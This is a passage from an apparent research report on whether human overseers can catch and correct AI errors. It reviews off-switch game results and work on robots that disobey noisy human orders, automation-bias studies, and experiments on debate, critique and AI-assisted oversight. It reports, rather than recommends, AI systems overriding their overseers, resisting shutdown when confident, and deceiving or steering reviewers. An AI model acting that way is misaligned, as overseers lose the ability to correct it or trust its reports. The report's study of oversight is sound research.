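Suppose U can take only two values, −L for a harmful action and C for a sound one. If acting at once is better than switching off, Δ equals p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·C, the bracketed term in the formula. If switching off is better, Δ is the gain from waiting for the overseer rather than switching off. The robot in this game therefore waits when waiting is better than both acting at once and switching off, so its compliance depends on how good the overseer is.

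The robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide. She lets the action through when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, so her choice gives the robot the information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then at least zero, and strictly positive if the robot has any doubt about whether U is good or bad, even if it is highly confident that U is good.

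Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler could not understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly. A big red off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible. More precisely, if the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(override)

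Here π′ measures how steeply the chance of letting an action through rises with its value, and Pr(override) is the chance that the human goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure (large σ²) and when the human's choices follow the value of the action (large E[π′]). It has less reason when it strongly favours one course and expects her to go against it. If she tends to stop good actions more often than bad ones, E[π′] is negative and the robot should never wait for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up paper, summarises Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' finding as a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. On this account, a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too sure of what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

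This partly supports the sceptic. Weak oversight makes correction less valuable, and it also gives an AI of this kind less reason to accept correction. Making the AI less sure of itself could strengthen that reason, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. They infer that incentives to allow oversight will probably be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

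But the toddler example is a good argument against an off switch only because everyone agrees that the car makes better decisions than the toddler. The drug company's operators cannot assume the same about their AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that even a robot that knew exactly what a human valued could choose a disastrous course if it lacked a fact that she had. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve her. An AI with some other goal would not have that reason to wait for its overseer, however good the overseer was.

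### A robot that disobeys for its owner's good

If overseers give bad orders, an AI that knows what they really want could do better by ignoring some of those orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when this is so. In its model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take some action. Both want the same result, but only she knows what she values. Her orders are noisy, so she sometimes asks for something that isn't best for her. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her values from her past orders and takes whichever action is best on that estimate.

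Milli and colleagues call the second robot's expected gain over obedience the *autonomy advantage*. They prove that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it can gain by disobeying, and in the long run it gains more when the human is less rational. It also takes longer to reach that gain with a less rational human, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

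This result favours sceptics of correction rights, but the proof relies on the robot having the right model of the human. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features, meaning properties of an outcome that the human might care about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with unnecessary features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

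Suppose the AI at the drug company has a detailed model of what its operators want from a drug, but the model leaves out the safety of the staff who handle the compounds. If the operators correctly ordered a halt to a dangerous synthesis, the order would look like random error to the AI, and the operators would seem irrational. The sceptic's case for letting the AI overrule weak overseers therefore assumes that its model has no such gaps, but these gaps are a main reason for wanting a right to correct the AI.

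Milli and colleagues also tested a partial safeguard. A robot that learns in a certain way should almost always agree with the first order a person gives it, so frequent disagreement with first orders suggests that its model is missing something. They had a robot obey its first ten orders even when it disagreed, and count the disagreements. If there were too many, it kept obeying. This robot did better than an unmodified one when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none were missing. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

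These results cover only one kind of bad overseer. Milli and colleagues model a human who knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order by chance. The drug company's operators would make systematic mistakes because they cannot follow the chemistry. An AI that treated those mistakes as random could misjudge what its operators value.

### Whether higher stakes make better overseers

A common reply to the inference, that superhuman AI is different because so much more is at stake, is partly right. If the harm (L) grows and the value lost to a needless stop (C) stays the same, L/C rises and a weaker overseer becomes worth having. But L and C can grow together. A research programme that could do a hundred times as much damage may also be worth a hundred times as much, and multiplying both L and C by 100 in the low-stakes case turns a loss of 0.07 into a loss of 7.

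The reply usually adds that people will oversee more carefully when the stakes are higher. This is a claim about h, and it needs its own evidence.

People overseeing automation could certainly take more care. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges never were. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, catching only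 about 35 percent of them, although accurate gauges were on the same screen.

On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. They knew it made mistakes and still failed to check it. More effort would presumably have helped, since the correct answer was in front of them.

Psychologists have tried to produce that effort by making people accountable, so that they expect to have to justify their decisions. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a master's thesis that reviews this research, reports that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors with automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52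 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in scenarios where the automation failed. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. When the researchers looked at the data again, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

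Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking, so this doesn't establish that accountability helps. An employer who requires people to answer for their decisions can't directly make them feel accountable, and the experiment that imposed this requirement on pilots found no clear benefit. The pilots may already have felt accountable, in which case the requirement would have added little. If so, higher stakes would also add little for other professionals who already take their work seriously.

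Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation, both with positive results. His count leaves out the experiment with pilots. He also notes that the studies were short, that the researcher was present as an authority figure, and that nobody knew how long the effect lasted. An operator who watches an AI for months with no authority figure present works under very different conditions.

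His own experiment removed the authority figure. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards, and the other half that he was collecting no data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions, which was his measure of whether they felt accountable. He tested eleven outcomes, so some could have differed by chance, and the game measured cooperation, not error detection.

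Money is another way to give overseers a stake, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no significant effect from telling participants about a possible £6 bonus. That stake is far smaller than a catastrophe. No ethical experiment can make lives depend on whether a volunteer spots an error, so evidence on very high stakes has to come from people doing their jobs.

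### Jobs where the stakes are already high

A bail judge decides whether someone goes to jail. A child protection worker may leave a child with a violent parent or take one from a loving home, and a pilot can kill everyone on board. These real-world stakes did not prevent the failures of oversight. Nine in ten of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The operator of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg had stopped watching the road. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that a system's interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

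These cases show that high stakes are not enough to ensure good oversight. Stakes may still have an effect, since nobody observed the same judges and operators making similar decisions with less at stake. The objection about stakes is stronger against the experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers judged defendants they would never meet. Anyone who relies only on those experiments to predict how people would oversee a dangerous AI should take it seriously.

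Higher stakes can prevent some oversight failures but not others. An organisation that fears disaster may hire more overseers and give them more time, better instruments and regular practice, which could prevent many failures caused by people not looking. But the chemists at the drug company might study the forty-page justification all night because lives depend on it, and they would still not understand the chemistry.

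Fear can also make an overseer more willing to order a stop. Suppose caution raises h from 0.2 to 0.4 and f from 0.1 to 0.25 for the overseer in the first two cases. She catches twice as many harmful actions, but she is no better at telling them from sound ones, and the ratio of f to h is slightly worse. The change raises the value from 1.91 to about 3.78 when L is 100, but it increases the loss from 0.07 to about 0.19 when L is 1. Anyone who reports that overseers caught more errors when the stakes were high should therefore also report f.

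Higher stakes may even discourage people from stopping a system. If the operators halt the research and the AI was right, everyone will see the lost months and know who caused them, but if the AI was wrong, nobody can be sure that halting it prevented a disaster. So the fear of blame that pushes bail judges towards detention would push the operators towards letting the system run, and this pressure will be stronger when the programme is more valuable.

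Accountability could make this worse if the operators answer to managers who want the work to continue. Wilkins cites a review of research on accountability between people, in which accountability helped most when people did not know the audience they would have to justify themselves to. Operators usually know their managers and what those managers hope to hear. A company that wants accountability to improve correction might have operators report to someone with no stake in the programme's success.

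### Counting the stakes twice

Someone who argues from high stakes can easily count them twice, once as a larger L and again as an assumed improvement in h. In the case of rare, subtle harm, L is already 1,000 and the right to correct is worth −0.08. Suppose a writer assumes, without evidence, that overseers will be alert because so much is at risk, and raises h from 0.02 to 0.2. The value becomes +0.10, so that assumption alone changes the right from harmful to useful.

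The off-switch game makes this mistake easy to commit without noticing. To represent human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a person who mostly goes wrong when little depends on the decision:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. Set β at 1. She then stops an action that does 1 unit of harm about 73 percent of the time, and one that does 5 units more than 99 percent of the time. However erratic she is, she never stops a harmful action less than half the time. An overseer with a catch rate of 2 percent cannot exist in this model.

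Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present this as a very simple model of human error. It suits a person who is sometimes careless but can still see what an action is worth, so it doesn't cover someone who can't. Using the model to show that people would reliably stop a catastrophic AI is circular, because its equation already assumes they would.

The easiest way to spot the double count is to ask where the figure for h came from. It should come from people overseeing comparable errors, and it should stay the same when L goes up unless separate evidence shows that it changes. People who say "when it really matters, people will pay attention" usually haven't offered that evidence. Even if people do pay attention, they can catch only the errors that attention can reveal.

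Sceptics make a different mistake when they cite a low catch rate without considering the stakes. The overseer who is a liability at L = 1 is worth having at L = 100, even with the same catch rate. To support their conclusion, sceptics would also have to estimate p, f, L and C, and show that L/C is below the break-even ratio. With a superhuman AI, p is likely to be the hardest of these to estimate, because the people estimating it may be the same ones who cannot tell the AI's harmful actions from its sound ones.

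## Whether AI assistance makes people better overseers

Some of the judges, police officers and online workers who oversaw narrow algorithms saw an explanation of a score, but none had an assistant that could look up a fact, search the output for mistakes or argue the opposite case. People who oversee a superhuman AI will presumably have such assistants. If the assistants help them catch errors that unaided people miss, the findings from courtrooms and laboratories poorly predict how well these overseers would do.

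Researchers can test this objection now by giving people AI help with tasks that are hard for them. They have found that the effect depends on what the assistant shows people. Some forms of help make people more accurate overall but worse at correcting the AI's mistakes.

### Critique, debate and evidence retrieval

In *critique*, an AI looks for flaws in another AI's work. Suppose the drug company's operators give a critic the forty-page justification. It returns a list of possible flaws, such as a toxicity estimate on page 23 that comes from tests on a different compound. The operators check each point, discard the mistaken ones and decide whether to halt the programme. They might never have found the error on page 23 alone, but they can see that the two compounds have different names. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022)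 describes a family of methods in which people also supervise the critic, with the same kind of AI help. A critic can still miss the flaw that matters. It can also report flaws that don't exist, which raises the false override rate if the operators believe it.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. An AI proposes an answer, then argues in turn for and against it, and a person judges which side is right. In the full version, training rewards each side for winning. One side might tell the operators that the cancelled experiments were redundant, and the other that they would have revealed a side effect. The operators then have to judge only the points on which the sides disagree. Recchia and colleagues point out that this works only if true arguments tend to persuade the judge more than false ones.

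In *evidence retrieval*, an AI finds material that bears on a claim so that a person can check it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google DeepMind that does this for sentences written by a chatbot. The system splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, picks out quotations, reasons about whether they support the claim, and labels the sentence accurate or inaccurate. An interface can show people all of this or leave out the last two steps, so that they draw their own conclusion from the quotations.

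All three methods mainly help people judge an output they are already looking at. They are less helpful to an operator who has to notice one bad action among thousands, and they don't help one who sees the problem but fears being blamed for stopping the work.

### The first experiments

Oversight of a system that knows more than anyone is hard to test because nobody can check the results. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting experts, and the experts then grade those answers.

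Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using existing answer keys instead of the experts. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while they answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and five people answering them. The researchers also excluded one person from each group who did far better unaided than the others, because the design requires people who lack the relevant knowledge.

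Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and offered a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered wrongly. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Participants may therefore have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the assistant when they didn't. That strategy beats both the person alone and the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't. But it requires no skill at spotting the model's errors, and its advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

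The message counts are inconclusive, though, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. That would produce the same pattern even if people questioned the assistant shrewdly. On the story questions, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

The debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 mostly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The researchers assigned the adviser's side so that it argued for the right answer half the time. In this setup, studies by Julian Michael and colleagues and by Akbir Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after a debate. Khan's group also found that judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser, which made them less accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges and let the adviser choose its side. They found no consistent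 overall advantage for debate, but the judges did better with it when the adviser chose the wrong answer.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a fair test of argument, but it is unlike the systems that people will oversee. People gain nothing by trusting such an adviser blindly, whereas those who blindly trust an AI that is right nine times in ten will be right just as often and appear to have good judgment.

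### What an accuracy score hides

Someone who copies the model's answer to every question gets the same score as the model. If she would have scored lower on her own, a researcher who measures only her accuracy will conclude that the AI's help made her a better overseer, even though she corrected none of the model's errors.

The formula for the value of a correction shows what the accuracy score leaves out. When a person's answer replaces the model's, her accuracy minus the model's accuracy is

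p·h − (1 − p)·f

This is the value of her oversight when L and C both equal 1. Comparing accuracy therefore assumes that letting an error through does as much harm as spoiling a good answer. That assumption is reasonable for an exam question but not for an AI agent about to delete a hospital's records.

People make this mistake when they report a "human-AI team" score without saying how the people did on the items the model got wrong. An aid that helped can also look useless by this measure, as in the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues.

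In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first guessed, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked, then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Talking to it raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, still below the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

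Before questioning the model, half of the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. This had no significant effect on their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did and were right more often when the model was wrong. The last finding comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, reading both arguments increased the share of the model's errors that people caught, a benefit that overall accuracy alone would not have shown.

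The published counts give a rough catch rate, h, of 37.5 percent for all participants combined, since the model was wrong on one question per person and 72 of the 192 people got that question right. Overall accuracy was 71 percent, so people must have answered incorrectly on about 18 percent of the questions the model got right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model changed to the right answer during the conversation, so the person hardly had to correct it. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's answers or worked out the right answer by piecing together what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

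### Evidence without a verdict

If people rely too heavily on the model's answer, the obvious remedy is to let them check it against other sources. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, paying 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. Participants read its answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question. Half also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

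The list didn't help, as people who had it answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, against 74 percent for those who didn't. Domain experts thought that only about 40 percent of its suggestions were likely to help a layperson, so a better list might have helped. The web searches were worse, because they made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including people who stood to earn $15 for every correct answer. They had probably found support for some of its claims and taken that as support for its conclusion. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

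Ten other people answered the same questions with a search engine but no AI help, and also averaged 73 percent. Ten people are too few to compare averages with any confidence, but strikingly, two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the result would be different if people saw the evidence without the answer. They recruited people online to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written for users was accurate. Their fact-checking system judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1 percent correctly. The system estimated its confidence by checking each sentence 50 times and counting how often it reached the same conclusion. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the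 majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time.

The researchers then split people into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the system's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people who saw the system's reasoning and labels were right 84 to 86 percent of the time when its label was right. But when the label was wrong, they did significantly worse than the unaided group. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the unaided group's.

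People who saw only the search results and selected quotations did better overall. When the system's hidden label was right, they were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided people. When the label was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for unaided people, a difference that could be due to chance. No other form of help improved people's judgment when the label was right without harming it when the label was wrong. The system may have found useful quotations but drawn the wrong conclusion from them, in which case it helped people to see the quotations without the conclusion.

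One group saw a complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This simple debate neither helped people when the system was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored it. The two-sided arguments about law and Lojban seem to have had more effect. One difference is that the fact-checkers could search the web, whereas people in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues could ask only the model. Earlier work also found that debate helps mainly when the debaters know things the judge doesn't.

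The best arrangement kept the system's label where it was confident and used the majority vote of people with evidence everywhere else. It reached 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent for the system alone. This is good evidence that people can improve on a system that is better than they are. But people reviewed only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and these included only about 111 of the roughly 236 that the system mislabelled. The system made the other 125 or so errors with confidence, so nobody reviewed them. The reviewers could therefore have caught at most about 47 percent of the system's errors. Overseers who rely on an AI to select what they review are vulnerable to omission errors.

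The benefit of evidence also faded in a later round, when the people in the pool had more practice at fact-checking and unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer helped them significantly on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with labels and confidence made them significantly worse than unaided people. A company that tests an aid on new staff would therefore need to test it again once they have experience.

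### Help that lowers the catch rate

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, is less encouraging. Its 416 participants made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, most of which resemble real oversight work. They decided, for example, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

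Some people worked unaided. Others used one of two aids:

- In *Top-N*, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. They appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that people would not simply take the first one.
- In *iterative subtask delegation*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest blank. It then broke the unresolved questions down further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

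Subtasks raised people's accuracy slightly, from 62.5 percent unaided to 64.5 percent, while Top-N left it almost unchanged at 61.7 percent.

Catch rates fell sharply with both Top-N and subtasks. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, unaided people were right 36.7 percent of the time and people with Top-N 20.6 percent. On the items that Gemini got wrong, unaided people were right 36.2 percent of the time and people with subtasks 21.8 percent. Overall scores barely moved because accuracy on the items that the models got right rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with subtasks.

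In one conversation from the study, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male. When then asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. All three people who judged the conversation without help correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's list of possible answers included the correct one, with the reason that the earlier reply had implied a gender, but two of the three people who saw the list chose "not deceptive". In one set of deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time, although they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred.

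The subtasks were meant to leave the hard parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5 percent of sessions. People mostly reviewed finished work, and its division into steps made it look more carefully reasoned than it was.

### The cost of the lost corrections

Shi and colleagues report enough detail to apply the value formula, though they don't weigh missed errors against spoiled answers themselves. This report adds that calculation. It assumes that the human verdict always replaces the model's, so L is the harm of a missed error and C is the harm of a spoiled answer. The last column is in units of C.

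| Overseers and model | Overall accuracy | Catch rate (h) | Items corrected | Items spoiled | Break-even L/C | Value per 100 items at L/C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, over Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 1.22 | 112 |
| Top-N, over Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 1.50 | 61 |
| Unaided, over Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 1.08 | 118 |
| Subtasks, over Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 0.87 | 73 |

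Top-N makes oversight harder to justify. A missed error must do 1.22 times as much harm as a spoiled answer before unaided people are worth having, and about 1.50 times as much before people with Top-N are. At every ratio of these harms where either group is worth having, the unaided group is worth more.

Subtasks improve oversight by one measure: they lower the break-even ratio from 1.08 to about 0.87, because people spoil only half as many right answers. But when an error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, subtasks reduce the value of oversight from about 118 to 73 per 100 items. They help when the ratio of these harms (L/C) is below about 1.4 and make oversight worse above that. A company might therefore gain from using subtasks to check restaurant recommendations, but would probably lose from using them to check an agent with access to a power grid.

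The same effect appeared for dangerous actions in the household robot tasks. Unaided people wrongly approved about 10.3 percent of the detailed unsafe plans. This rose to 18.8 percent with Top-N and 15.1 percent with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans also rose.

These comparisons do not prove that the aids caused the fall. Shi and colleagues collected each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also sorted items by whether the model was right when it answered alone, but people sometimes saw different advice. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted, which may partly explain Top-N's poor results there. Each aid also used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

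Even so, one unusual dataset probably doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers analyzed the results by person and weighted the eight datasets equally, accuracy on the items the model got wrong still fell by 12.6 points with Top-N and 10.8 points with subtasks. People's tendency to pass over a correct answer on the list also suggests how the aid could do harm.

Small choices in handling the data can reverse a finding like this. On one dataset, the unaided condition initially included extra answers from earlier work, giving it about seven answers per question, while the aided conditions had about three. A vote among more people is more accurate, so unaided oversight looked better than it was until the researchers removed the extra answers. Comparisons of aided and unaided overseers should therefore have the same number of people judge each item.

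A company could also try to keep both benefits by following the human verdict only where people are likely to be right. A perfect rule for choosing between unaided people and Sonnet would have reached 78.0 percent accuracy, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone, because people were sometimes right when Sonnet was wrong. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, and found no rule that reliably identified such cases. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below using whichever was more accurate alone, the people or the model.

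### Assistants with the same blind spots

In most of these experiments, the assistant was the model people were overseeing or a closely related one. Asking a model to help check its own answer is a weak test, because whatever caused its mistake is likely to affect its help too. The drug company could instead use an assistant from a different developer.

An overseer can be worth having because she makes different mistakes from the system, even if she makes more of them. Aids that draw her towards the model's answer remove that advantage. Shi and colleagues measured how closely two judges' errors fall on the same items, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (always the same items). Sonnet and Gemini, which come from competing companies, scored 0.60, while unaided people scored about 0.41 with either model. On seven of the eight datasets, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did,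 although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI help makes human oversight work, but it depends on people having a useful opinion of their own. The people in this study were about as accurate as the models. The drug company's operators can't follow the chemistry, so they have much less independent judgment to lose, and help could do more for them. Among the eight datasets, unaided people did worst on questions about when the law or medicine requires treating groups differently. They got 38 percent of the held-out items right, and both aids raised their accuracy on those items by more than 30 percentage points. But the two models scored 72 and 84 percent on the same items, so people could have gained that much by copying the models' answers. To show that an aid improves correction where people know little, researchers would need to report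 how often those people caught the model's errors with and without it.

Shi and colleagues suggest that as the capability gap grows, assistants may have to produce evidence, tests or smaller questions that people can check for themselves. A critic that sends the operators to page 23 does this, because they can compare the compounds' names without trusting the critic. Evidence retrieval comes closest among the methods tested, but Jain and colleagues built their system to find relevant quotations. An assistant with a stake in the outcome could choose genuine quotations that all support the same conclusion, as Armstrong's valet did with the photo albums. None of the three recent studies tested people against an assistant trained to mislead them.

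## Obvious errors and subtle ones

Most studies of overseers give them hard cases. A bail judge has to guess what a stranger will do, and a volunteer has to decide whether a chatbot is right about contract law. People who want a right to correct an advanced AI may have a much easier task in mind, such as stopping it if it starts killing people. Nobody needs special skill to see that this is wrong. If they need the right only for flagrant errors, low catch rates on hard cases are poor evidence that the right is worth little.

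### The messiah who poisons a few followers

In an online exchange, one writer compared a corrigible superintelligent AI to a "superintelligent messiah" who sincerely wants to help his followers. They do whatever he suggests, and he might come to believe that they should all drink cyanide. A commenter replied that corrigibility would still help a great deal. A corrigible messiah might poison a few followers, but unlike an incorrigible one, he would stop once people found out and told him to.

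The commenter saw a weakness in this, because the messiah could secretly poison everyone at once and leave nobody to correct him. But an AI that thinks it is doing good has no reason to hide what it does, so its harmful acts should be visible unless it is so intelligent that it acts too fast or too strangely for people to follow. The commenter was therefore most confident about an AI that is only slightly superhuman, accepts correction and explains its plans. The first writer agreed, but feared that such an AI could lead humanity to settle for a far worse future than it might have had, without doing anything that looked like a crime.

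The formula for the value of a correction right shows why the argument is attractive. Overseers who order a stop only when they see something obviously wrong will rarely stop a sound action, so the false override rate f is close to zero. The right then does little harm, even if they judge harder questions badly. How much good it does depends on whether people actually catch obvious errors and on how much of the danger comes from those errors.

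### A fault in a child-welfare tool

The best field evidence that people catch a machine's faults comes from a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the child will be reported again or removed from home. The program also flags the reports with the highest risk of removal, and workers need a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, which made many of the scores wrong.

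*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. When the program showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the reports that deserved a higher score and around 30 percent of the others. The investigations supported their choices, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, but to only 15 percent of the others. Workers also investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

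*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a fuller 2022 analysis by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), covered 10,946 reports from the program's first 17 months. By their count, the program showed the right score for only 22 percent of reports, too low a score for 53 percent and too high a score for 24 percent, although some of these mismatches reflect later changes in a family's file. Most errors were small, and only 10 percent of cases were off by more than 5 points. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had one, yet workers investigated these about as often as the reports that had it.

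The workers could draw on much more than the score. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which contained the correct values even while the program was reading zeros. Many had learned the job before the program existed. The online workers who judged defendants from short profiles had almost none of this.

With that information, a worker didn't need to realise that a score was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the errors weren't random. A false zero lowers a score only if the family has a history to erase, so the families scored too low were probably often those with long records. A worker who opened the file would see the record and investigate, whatever the score was. This protection is real, but it comes from a skilled worker giving her own information more weight than a mildly wrong score, so it doesn't show that she can recognise when the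 tool is broken.

The evidence about mistaken flags is much weaker. The 2022 data contained only 41, and if the earlier data held a similar number, the gap between 57 and 66 percent could easily be chance. Fogliato and colleagues found a hint of automation bias. Workers seemed more likely to investigate wrongly flagged reports than similar reports with no flag, and the investigations of wrongly flagged reports seemed less likely to lead to services. Both findings could be true, since workers may follow a wrong flag less often than a right one but still investigate more often than they would without any flag.

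The workers also seem not to have realised that the program was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the fault if the program had displayed the data behind each score, though they might equally have trusted that display and stopped opening the records. For its first four months, the program even gave newborns a score of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. The call workers corrected many individual decisions while the faulty program kept running. To use a right to correct an AI, someone has to conclude from many such odd cases that the system needs to be stopped or repaired.

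### Obvious errors that people missed

The Detroit arrest is the clearest example of an obvious error that human review failed to stop. Kashmir Hill described it in the *New York Times* in June 2020. Michigan's state police ran a still from a shop's security video through a face recognition program, which returned Robert Williams's driving licence photograph. They wrote in their report that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. They arrested him in January 2020, about ten months after the search, and held him for some 30 hours. When Williams held the still next to his face, a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

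Comparing the man with the picture took seconds, but nobody did it until he was in custody. Even an obvious error gets through if nobody checks. The contractor gave the police a second check, but she had seen the theft only on the same video, so a resemblance that misled the program could easily mislead her too.

In experiments that vary the size or type of error, people catch obvious errors more easily than subtle ones but still miss many obvious ones. The teachers studied by Dong and colleagues caught the largest planted errors nearly twice as often as the smallest, but missed almost half of the largest. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people approved about a tenth of the detailed unsafe plans for a household robot.

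In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) varied the type of error more systematically. They asked 450 people in Germany to report the two illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law each post broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw one law highlighted by an AI with a short reason, and the rest saw the AI's arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI help got correct help on one post and wrong help on the other.

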